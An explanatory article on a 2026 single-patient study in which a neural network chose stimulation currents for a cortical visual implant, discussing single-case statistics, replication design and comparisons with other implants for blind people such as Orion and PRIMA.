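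Smith and Little (2018) give the best defence of these designs in *Small is beautiful*. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how memories fade over time by testing only himself, and that Gustav Fechner did most of his work on the strength of sensations the same way. Both results have held up for more than a century. Vision researchers still often publish measurements from two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign that these findings replicate badly. They concede that people remember the old studies that lasted and forget the rest.

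They also simulated four participants, some or all of whom had a certain effect in their response times. Each participant contributed 400 response times per condition. Analysing the participants one by one detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. Averaging all four worked about as well when everyone had the effect, but detected it only about 30% of the time if even one person lacked it.

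The implant experiment suits this approach well. Currents and neural signals are physical quantities that researchers can measure precisely, and the forward model makes exact predictions rather than just predicting that one method will do better. Averaging across people would make little sense, because electrode 28 in one brain has no counterpart in another.

Smith and Little treat each participant as a separate replication, so a study of three people contains three experiments. They don't argue that one participant is enough to generalise. By their count, the 2026 study is a single experiment that nobody has yet repeated. They also recommend more participants when researchers want to learn about a population, when each person can provide only a little data, or when measuring a phenomenon changes it. The last condition may apply here, since both stimulation and practice can change the visual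 cortex.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* makes the opposite case, warning that studies with too few participants usually miss real effects and tend to overestimate the effects they do find. This mainly affects estimates of an average across people, because thousands of stimulations can measure an effect in one man quite precisely. But selective publication of single cases can still exaggerate the effect. Suppose that the AI reduces error by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between patients, and that researchers publish single cases only when the reduction is at least 20%. The published reductions would then average about 33%, even if every team had measured its own patient perfectly.

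There is no sign that this team picked its best patient. Alfaro and colleagues mention four participants in the Spanish trial, but two of them, a 57-year-old woman and a 65-year-old man, had finished before Beyeler's group arrived in 2024. Still, *Neuron* would have been less likely to publish the result if the AI had failed.

### What counts as an experiment on one person

Many reports about one patient are not experiments. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016), in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, reserve the term "single-case experiment" for studies in which researchers deliberately switch an intervention on and off, or switch between interventions, and measure the outcome repeatedly throughout. This excludes descriptions written afterwards and studies that measure the outcome only once before treatment and once after. Professional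 guidelines also ask researchers to demonstrate the effect at least three times, because some other change could easily coincide with the intervention once but is unlikely to do so three times.

The 2026 comparison would easily meet this standard if the team switched back and forth between the AI and conventional methods, which Tate and colleagues call an alternating-treatments design. If the team instead tested the conventional methods for some weeks and then the AI, the comparison would be an A-B design. Tate and colleagues class that as only partly experimental, because anything else that changed between the two phases could explain any difference in results.

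Medicine's version is the N-of-1 trial, in which one patient switches repeatedly between treatments, often in random order and without knowing which is which. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025) report in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* that more than 2,000 patients have taken part in published N-of-1 trials. The purpose of these trials is usually to find the best treatment for that patient, so a result is useful even if it applies to nobody else. The implant experiment is valuable almost entirely for what it suggests about other people, because the surgeons had planned from the start to remove the array.

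De Carvalho and colleagues describe two problems that also apply to testing the implant. One is a time trend, such as gradual improvement that would have happened under any treatment. The other is carryover, when the effect of one treatment lasts into the next. Doctors often deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments. A pause of some seconds might be enough for neurons to recover if stimulation has briefly suppressed them, but no pause removes what a person has learned. Stimulation may also have longer-lasting effects on the cortex. A poster by Adrián Villamarín-Ortiz at The Brain and the Chip is about changes in the network of the human visual cortex across stimulation sessions.

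The 26 items on the SCRIBE checklist include whether the researchers randomised the order of conditions, who was unaware of which condition was in use, how many trials each session contained, any adverse events, and the raw data. *N-of-1 trials*, an article on personalised medicine, adds that a report should explain how the analysis dealt with carryover from one condition to the next and with the similarity between one person's measurements. These guidelines are for behavioural and medical treatments, so a neuroscience paper does not have to follow them. But the same details would help readers judge the comparison between the AI and the conventional methods, and the abstract in *Neuron* is too short to include them.

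### Thousands of stimulations, one patient

Some simple statistics show how little a single success can establish about other patients. Suppose that the method works in a share p of all patients. The chance that it works in every one of n randomly chosen patients is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a lower bound on the success rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For a single success, the bound is 5%. If the method worked in only one patient in twenty, a team would still have a 5% chance of seeing it work in the first person it tried. The bound rises quickly with more patients:

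| Patients in whom the method works | One-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

It would take at least five successes in a row to support the claim that the method works in most patients. With one failure among five patients, the results would no longer support it. The Spanish trial plans to include five participants, but not all of them will have tested this method.

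The 5% bound is based only on the number of patients. People's visual cortices have much in common, so this man is unlikely to be the only person whose responses a network could learn. A reasonable guess for the true success rate is therefore well above 5%, but that guess is based more on general knowledge of the brain than on this experiment.

The number of stimulations doesn't change the bound, because they all came from the same man. They are also worth less than their number suggests even as evidence about him. Measurements from one day tend to resemble one another, since they share that day's electrode condition, alertness and general level of activity. If N is the number of measurements, m the number per day and ρ (rho) the correlation between measurements from the same day, the effective number of independent measurements is

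N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

DeepTech counted 5,818 random stimulations over 26 days, or about 224 a day. If results from the same day had a correlation of 0.05, meaning that differences between days account for 5% of the variation, these stimulations would provide as much information as about 480 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the equivalent number to about 1,800, and one of 0.2 would lower it to about 130.

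More stimulations on the same days would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.05, doubling the daily number would raise the effective total from 480 to only about 500, and no number of stimulations on those 26 days could raise it above 520. Doubling the number of days would raise the effective total to 960.

This formula is for an average over all the measurements, such as the man's mean response to stimulation. A comparison between two methods can avoid the problem if the researchers alternate the methods on the same day, because anything unusual about that day then affects both equally. Suppose they test each method 100 times, again with a correlation of 0.05. If they test one method on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the standard error of the difference is 0.34 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. If they alternate the methods on the same day, it is 0.14 times.

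De Carvalho and colleagues warn that common tests such as the t-test assume independent measurements, so their results can be misleading for repeated measurements of one person. A cruder but safer analysis treats each day as one result. If the AI had the smaller average error on every one of eight test days, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times, however similar the measurements within each day were.

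### How patients differ

The procedure might work in other patients, though nobody expects the network trained on this man to do so. Researchers would record each person's responses to thousands of stimulations, train a new network on them, and use it to choose the currents. UCSB Computer Science says that cortical responses vary between individuals. That would be a serious problem for a fixed rule, but some of these differences matter less when the network is trained on each person's own responses.

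The method could also fail in a patient who has too few working electrodes, recordings too noisy for the network to learn from, or responses that drift so fast that the network is out of date before the team can use it. Some patients couldn't manage 26 days of recordings.

One difference between the patients is the cause of their blindness. The woman in the 2021 study and the 65-year-old had damaged optic nerves, but the 27-year-old had a brain injury. Herrick suggests that cortical implants could eventually help some people blinded by strokes, neurodegenerative diseases or brain injuries, if their visual cortex can still respond. How well it responds may vary greatly even among patients with the same diagnosis, since two head injuries rarely damage the same tissue.

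Alfaro and colleagues write that the other three participants in the trial had no pupillary reflexes when they joined. The 27-year-old was very probably one of those three, because he received his implant in 2024 and their paper appeared in February 2026. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light runs from the eye through the optic nerve to the brainstem and back, without passing through the visual cortex, so an injury confined to the cortex would normally spare it. If he had lost the reflex, his injury had probably damaged his eyes, his optic nerves or the nerves that control the pupils, though it could have damaged the cortex as well.

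Participants also differ in how long they have been blind. The woman had seen no light for 16 years and the 65-year-old for less than four. Long blindness doesn't seem to erase the cortex's map of the visual field. *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which an orderly map survived for years after people lost their sight. This is encouraging for a prosthesis that depends on the map, but neurons may still respond less strongly or less predictably than before.

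Age might matter too. The man was 30 years younger than the woman and 38 years younger than the other man. The brain's ability to change and stamina for daily sessions both tend to decline with age.

The position of the array also depends on each person's anatomy. In the 65-year-old, the surgeons placed it near the border between the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. A shift of a few millimetres can put the array in a different area or a different part of the visual field map.

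John Pezaris told Science Media Centre Spain that the results from the two volunteers in the group's 2025 study were largely consistent but not identical. He expected that the findings might need adjusting for other people because visual cortices respond so differently. That study looked at whether activity and perception went together. The 2026 forward model had to learn a more complex relationship, so the 2026 result may vary more from person to person.

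Trial volunteers are also not a random sample of blind people. Even five successes out of five would be evidence mainly about people who meet the Spanish trial's entry rules and are willing to have brain surgery without expecting any benefit.

### The man who regained some sight

The 65-year-old's case shows how hard it can be to work out why one patient changed. He lost the sight in his right eye at the end of 2018 and in his left six weeks later from non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a failure of the blood supply to the optic nerves. Before the implant, he couldn't perceive light, and his brain produced almost no measurable response to a flickering checkerboard. His left pupil still reacted weakly to light.

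Surgeons implanted the array three years and ten months after the man went blind. Two days later, during the first tests of individual electrodes, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. This was natural sight, not phosphenes. Alfaro and colleagues switched the array off for all later assessments of his vision. Within a month, he got top scores on a test of light and motion perception that he had failed before surgery.

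His visual acuity, the ability to see fine detail, also improved. After six months, it was 23 times the baseline with both eyes open. That figure needs some care because the baseline can't be a score from this acuity test, which the team hadn't attempted before surgery, when he couldn't see the screen. He could now read large characters and felt more confident moving around, but his vision was still within the World Health Organization's range for blindness.

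The electrical evidence was mixed. Responses from his left eye grew stronger, which supports his reports, but they also became slower than normal for a time. Responses from his right eye stayed weak throughout, although that eye's acuity improved 15-fold.

The obvious explanation is that stimulating the cortex restored some sight. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that it may have strengthened dormant connections or released substances that help neurons grow. Nerve fibres could hardly have regrown in two days, so if stimulation caused the first improvement, it probably made existing connections more effective. But surgeons had inserted the array two days before that improvement, and the insertion could also have had effects.

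The team also tried to spend at least half an hour a day training him on visual tasks such as finding objects and telling letters apart. Alfaro and colleagues believe that this training and his motivation played a significant role. Training may explain some of the later progress, but it can't easily explain what he saw on the second day.

Spontaneous recovery is another possibility. Up to 42.7% of people with NAION regain at least three lines on an eye chart, but usually within weeks and rarely after more than two or three months. A recovery after almost four years would be extraordinary, and it would also have had to start two days after the operation by coincidence. The patient may also have had a trace of vision before the operation that the tests missed, as the faint reaction of his left pupil suggests.

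After the surgeons removed the array, his vision was fairly stable for two months and then declined, particularly in the right eye, but 18 months after removal it was still 11 times the baseline. The decline would make equal sense if he had needed the stimulation or if he had needed the daily practice, which was part of the same experimental programme.

An experiment could have separated these explanations by starting and stopping the stimulation several times while the training continued. Nobody had planned one, because the trial wasn't meant to restore natural sight. The case therefore provides strong evidence that he recovered, but little evidence of what caused the recovery. The Ophthalmologist's *When the Visual Cortex Surprises Us* (2026) also concludes that one case doesn't make cortical implants a treatment for NAION.

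We also can't tell from his case how often such recoveries happen. He was the only one of the four participants to have one, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 81%.

### Could a recovery have affected the 2026 results?

The 27-year-old probably didn't regain natural sight. If he was one of the four participants, he had no substantial recovery, because only the 65-year-old was reported to have a measurable and lasting improvement. A smaller or temporary change is harder to rule out, and it would affect some of the 2026 comparisons much more than others.

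| Comparison | Methods tested in separate periods | Methods alternated at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reaching the target response | Could be distorted | Safe from a slow recovery |
| Current needed | Could be distorted | Safe from a slow recovery |
| Consistency of perception | Could be distorted | Mostly safe, but less precise |
| Recorded activity against stimulation settings as predictors | Could be distorted | Could be distorted |

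A recovery of sight takes days or months. If the AI and the conventional methods alternated within each session, both would have been tested with the cortex in the same condition, so a recovery couldn't have favoured either. It could still have made his reports less precise, because he might sometimes have mistaken light in the room for a phosphene. Such mistakes would affect both methods and would be more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.

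The link that the forward model learned between currents and responses is also fairly safe, because the researchers trained it mostly on random patterns.

The comparison between recorded brain activity and stimulation settings as predictors of phosphenes is the result most vulnerable to any natural sight he had regained. If someone walked past during a trial, the movement could have raised the activity in his visual cortex and also made him report a light. The recording would then have predicted his report correctly, while the stimulation settings would have contained no information about the movement. This could make recorded activity look like a better predictor of phosphenes than it is. Covering his eyes would prevent the problem, but randomising the stimulation would not.

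### What a replication should fix in advance

Nobody can repeat the experiment in the same man, so a replication has to use new patients. De Carvalho and colleagues advise researchers to register their plan before recruiting anyone. Otherwise, a team could try several error measures and report the one on which the AI did best.

The plan should name one main error measure and a rule for choosing the target responses. It should list the competing methods, including a well-tuned linear model, and give them all the same training data and current limits. It should also state the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

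The team should train the network on one set of days and test it on later ones, with a fixed rule for any retraining in between. On each test day, the team should use the methods in random order, mixed with blanks. Neither the participant nor the person recording the answers should know which method comes next. The team should cover the participant's eyes during these tests. It should also test his natural vision before surgery and every month afterwards with the array switched off.

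The number of test days affects how often a method that works will seem to fail. Suppose a patient counts as a success if the AI beats the best conventional method on so many days that chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time. With ten test days, the AI has to win on at least nine. If its true chance of winning on any day is 90%, it will reach that mark in only 74% of patients, so a method that works well would seem to fail in about one patient in four. With 20 days, it has to win on at least 15, and it will do so in 99% of patients.

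In a series of five patients, the chance that all five would count as successes is 22% with ten test days each and 94% with twenty. The team should also specify in its plan how many patients it will include, and should count everyone who receives an implant for the experiment, even if the array fails before the AI is tested. If the team dropped those patients, the results would apply only to people whose implants work well.

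Another team should run at least part of the series. Pezaris expected other groups to test the strategies from the 2025 study. Repeating the work in an independent laboratory would show whether the 2026 method depends on skills or equipment particular to Elche. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends the existing extension for N-of-1 trials. That extension also covers series of such trials and would give the teams a common reporting format.

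Even a small series of patients will take years to assemble. An American wireless implant reached only its third recipient in October 2026, according to Laws, and *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* reports six participants in the Orion trial. Hahn et al. (2025) note that most reports on Utah arrays in people with paralysis also covered only one or two people, so they analysed 20 years of recordings from the BrainGate trials together. Visual implant teams could pool their data too, but only if they record the same outcomes in the same way from the first patient onwards.

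## How does the result compare with other implants for blind people?

The Elche result mainly concerns how closely the recorded neural activity matched a target. Teams behind other implants have mostly measured whether people can use what they see for tasks such as finding a bright square or an empty chair. A good result on one measure doesn't show that an implant would do well on the other.

| Implant | People | Longest time in place | Channels | Best documented result | Records neural activity? |
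|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elche array, 2026 study | 1 | 6 months | 96 | Steering recorded activity towards a target | Yes |
| Illinois wireless implant | 3 | About 4 years | 400, 512 and 544 | Telling which way a person is walking, finding an empty chair | No |
| Orion | 6 | About 6 years | 60 | Locating a square, judging the direction of a moving bar | Not described |
| Blindsight | 0 | None | Unclear | None | Unclear |
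| PRIMA (in the eye) | 38 in the main trial | 3 years in that trial | 378 | Reading letters and words | Not described |

### The Illinois wireless implant

The implant most similar to the Elche array is the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its electrodes also penetrate the cortex, but they sit on many separate 5 mm discs, with 16 electrodes each, rather than on one array with a cable. A coil outside the head sends the discs power and commands wirelessly. *Wireless Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP) without intracranial cabling* explains that cables pull on the electrodes and can damage the tissue.

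Surgeons implanted the wireless prosthesis in one person in 2022, a second in 2024 and a third in 2026. Rush University Medical Center announced the third operation on 29 October, but it took place months earlier. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant Advances the Frontier* (2026), dated 7 May, says the surgery happened that week. The inventor, Philip Troyk, told Laws that the surgeons used their own discretion in the first two operations but targeted exact locations in the third.

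Almost all the evidence about what the implant can do comes from the first recipient. *Functional outcomes from the IntraCortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP)* (Dagnelie, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which he wore glasses with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. He judged the direction of wide stripes correctly 27 times out of 30. He was right 70% of the time both when picking a household object from four (chance is 25%) and when picking a size from three (chance is 33%). He could also tell which way a person was walking and which chair was empty. For those last two tasks, the abstract gives only test statistics, which show that he did better than chance but not how often he was wrong. Without stimulation, he did no better than chance on any task.

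He did all this with seven to nine phosphenes, which he described as "blips on a radar screen" in Freethink's *Brain implant for “artificial vision” is still working after 2 years*. He can tell from the dots that something is there, but he has to use his other senses to work out what it is. According to Laws, the device doesn't let people recognise faces, read or give up a cane, and the team still has to move it from the laboratory into users' daily lives.

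After three years, 366 of the first recipient's 400 electrodes still worked, and he could tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones when each stripe was only about a fifth of a degree wide (2.4 cycles per degree). Oddly, he did better when the team paused the stimulation for more than half of each second. Freethink reported that participants would have the implant removed after one to three years, but Illinois Tech now describes it as permanent and says that testing has gone on for more than four years.

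Safety is less certain. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* (Stephan, Troyk and colleagues, 2025) describes one seizure in each of the first two recipients. The first man's seizure came after the team drove all 16 electrodes of one disc almost simultaneously at 60 μA. It stopped a minute and a half after he received a nasal spray, and he had no lasting symptoms. The second man had only brief visual symptoms, and the team didn't recognise the seizure until they reviewed the recording several days later. Of the 40 people known to have had implants in this part of the brain, eight had seizures caused by stimulation, and one died.

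### Orion

Orion has 60 electrodes that lie on the surface of the cortex. Six people received it in 2018 and 2019. In the two-year results, which MPO (2021) published as a company announcement, all five participants tested located a white square on a dark screen significantly better with the system on than off. Four of the five were also better at judging which way a bar was moving. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, Orion's users can locate fist-sized targets.

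Comparing each person's performance with the system on and off is sensible, but users can presumably tell when it is on and may try harder then. A stricter control would keep the stimulation on but make it unrelated to the scene in front of the user.

The six-year results look good for a brain implant. Koff (2026), in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, reports that fewer than 4% of the electrodes failed and that the only serious adverse event was an early seizure, which did not recur after the team adjusted the stimulation. However, surgeons removed the device from three of the six participants after three years, so at most three people used it for the full six years. All the participants received mildly positive or positive scores when observers rated their functional vision.

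Researchers have also used Orion to trace letters by stimulating its electrodes in sequence. This evidence is limited because only one of the six Orion participants took part in the study, *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision*.

Orion's future depends on funding as well as medical results. Its original developer, Second Sight, discontinued an earlier retinal implant, Argus II, after commercial difficulties, even though more than 350 people were using it. A successor company, Cortigent, now owns Orion and hopes to run a larger trial.

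### Blindsight

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has not published a human result for Blindsight, its planned visual cortex implant. On 4 December 2026, Delgado (2026) reported that the first human implantation would come "soon", following Musk's statement the day before. A month earlier, Musk had called the device ready "from an engineering standpoint" and said it was waiting for regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*).

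There is some reason to doubt Blindsight's timing, because Musk said in June 2025 that the first implants would come within six to 12 months, and that window has closed. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* also warns of an invented story about a blind cat on a look-alike news site, which is a reason to be suspicious of reports of Blindsight trial results. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the device a breakthrough designation in September 2024, which speeds up its review but isn't an approval.

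zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, includes people blind from birth among those the device would help. That conflicts with Fernández's view that their visual cortex never learned to process sight, and both the Elche and Illinois trials require years of earlier vision. Until someone born blind has tried such an implant, there is little basis for the promise.

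### PRIMA, and the people it can't help

The best results for reading come from PRIMA, an eye implant made by Science Corporation. It is a 2 mm square chip that surgeons place under the retina. Glasses with a camera project near-infrared light onto the chip, and its 378 pixels turn that light into current that stimulates the surviving retinal cells. The company announced on 22 July 2026 that it could sell PRIMA in the European Union for advanced macular degeneration (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*).

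Science Corporation says that 80% of patients in its published trial had a meaningful improvement in visual acuity, and that 84% reported they could read letters, numbers and words. Some reached an acuity of 20/42, close to normal, but only with the system's zoom. The picture is small and black and white, and the company's chief executive, Max Hodak, compares seeing it to looking through a straw.

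The three-year follow-up is harder to interpret because the trial assessed the vision of only 18 of the 38 people who received the chip. Of those 18, 14 (78%) could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart than before. Across all 38, the figure would be 37% if none of the other 20 had improved that much, and 89% if all of them had. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) points out that missing results aren't the same as failed devices, but the company needs to explain them.

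PRIMA's users can do far more than anyone with a cortical implant, but more of their visual system still works to begin with. In macular degeneration, the chip has to replace only the light-sensitive cells, because much of the retina's own processing remains. The same is true of Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that also damages central vision. IT之家's *Neuralink前总裁的视力芯片，让遗传性眼病患者重新读出了单词* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the first Stargardt patient received PRIMA in Sydney in May 2026 and was reading words by the second training session.

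A retinal device can't replace a damaged optic nerve or the retinal ganglion cells that feed it, so it can't help some people with retinal detachment or childhood glaucoma. It also can't help people who have lost their eyes or have damage to the thalamus, the relay between the optic nerve and the cortex. Orion's research grant, as posted on Grantome, lists the thalamus among the sites of damage that a cortical implant could bypass. PRIMA's success doesn't make cortical implants redundant, because most people who need one couldn't use PRIMA.

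### Which implants could use the Elche method?

The Elche method works only with an implant that records as well as stimulates. That rules out the current Illinois discs, which Stephan and colleagues say can't record brain activity. The published descriptions of Orion and PRIMA cover only stimulation. It is unclear whether Blindsight will record, although Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, reads neural signals to let people control devices by thought.

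Without recordings, the Illinois team has had to rely on participant reports. They measured thresholds for 2,030 combinations of electrodes and settings, some up to 55 times, over periods of up to 1,022 days. When they stimulate several electrodes together, they set each one to the same multiple of its own threshold, such as 1.8 times. With the camera on, an electrode group switches on when the matching part of the image is bright enough. This is a carefully calibrated version of the fixed rule that the Elche controllers are meant to replace.

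Scalp electrodes are a poor substitute for an implant that records. The Illinois team used two channels of scalp recording to watch for seizures, but these rarely picked up a response to stimulation through a single electrode. The team also couldn't record this way while the user was walking around, which worried them because abnormal activity can outlast the stimulation without the user noticing. An implant that records could monitor for such activity, so recording would be useful for safety even if nobody used it to choose the currents.

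Adding it to a wireless implant would not be easy. The Elche array sends its signals through a cable and a connector fixed to the skull, which is acceptable for a six-month laboratory study but much less suitable for lifelong use.

### Is the visual cortex itself the limit?

Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton of the University of Washington think that better hardware will run into a biological limit. In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (2024), they built a computer model of the primary visual cortex, V1. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. To predict the phosphene that a current will produce, the model calculates which neurons the current excites and adds up their receptive fields, giving more weight to the most active neurons.

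The predictions matched the thresholds, brightness ratings and drawings of people in earlier studies quite well, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.88. They also imply that a phosphene can't be much smaller than the receptive fields of the neurons that produce it, even if the electrode is very fine. In the model, shrinking the patch of stimulated cortex below a radius of about half a millimetre brings little benefit.

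Packing electrodes more densely doesn't help much either. With the standard settings of the model, a millimetre of cortex covers less of the visual field near the centre of gaze than further out. At a distance of e degrees from the centre, one degree of the visual field takes up

15 / (e + 0.5) millimetres of cortex,

and a receptive field is about

0.16 + 0.08e degrees long.

From these two formulas one can work out how far apart the phosphenes from neighbouring electrodes on a Utah array, 0.4 mm apart, should be:

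| Distance from centre of gaze | Shift between neighbouring phosphenes | Length of a receptive field | Electrode spacing for a shift of one full receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.04° | 0.24° | 2.4 mm |
| 5° | 0.15° | 0.56° | 1.5 mm |
| 10° | 0.28° | 0.96° | 1.4 mm |

Near the centre, neighbouring phosphenes should overlap almost completely, which fits the 2021 Spanish study, where two electrodes usually produced a single phosphene. The last column shows why Fine and Boynton make the surprising recommendation that electrodes should be sparser in the part of the cortex that handles central vision. The Illinois results are also consistent with this, since the man saw only seven to nine phosphenes in the camera tests, or roughly one per disc, even though the seven discs had 112 electrodes in total.

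An implant that covers more cortex can still add new phosphenes, so this doesn't limit their total number. The limit isn't absolute either, because normal vision resolves details much finer than a single receptive field by comparing the responses of many neurons. Fine and Boynton accept that an implant could achieve higher resolution if it stimulated only the neurons with the smallest receptive fields. But they estimate that producing one sharp point would require stimulating hundreds or thousands of neurons in the right way, and no current electrode can do that.

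Fine and Boynton's model has limitations. It covers only V1, although surgeons often find neighbouring areas easier to reach, and it takes its receptive fields from measurements in macaques. It also leaves out electrical and most neural interactions between electrodes, which the Elche forward model was built to learn. A controller that exploits those interactions might produce activity that Fine and Boynton's model can't represent. The evidence so far doesn't support this possibility, since the Elche team found that the responses they could achieve stayed within the cortex's own patterns of activity.

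The phosphenes these implants produce can be unreliable as well as blurred. Beyeler was talking about adapting to each brain when he told UCSB Computer Science that a useful prosthesis "cannot rely on a fixed recipe". A blurred phosphene that appears every time is more useful than one that comes and goes. If a shape needs nine phosphenes and each appears 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole shape appears only 13% of the time. At 98% each, it appears 83% of the time, even if the phosphenes are no sharper.

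The benefit of adaptation depends on how unstable the phosphenes are. In the first Illinois recipient, thresholds varied between days by a median of 16%, but by as much as 240%. A current set at 1.8 times threshold would be enough for the typical change but not for the largest ones. An adaptive controller could catch those failures and use less current the rest of the time by keeping a smaller safety margin. Fine and Boynton suggest using their model to train deep-learning software that looks for the best stimulation pattern.

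Even perfect control may not make letters readable if all the electrodes fire together. In Fine and Boynton's simulations, letters were unreadable when the electrodes fired together and readable when they fired in sequence, as patients had reported. This happened even though the model included no electrical interference between electrodes. Fine and Boynton suspect that the brain doesn't group simultaneous phosphenes into one shape. If they are right, matching a target pattern of activity more exactly won't make the letter appear, and the controller will have to plan a sequence of patterns over time.
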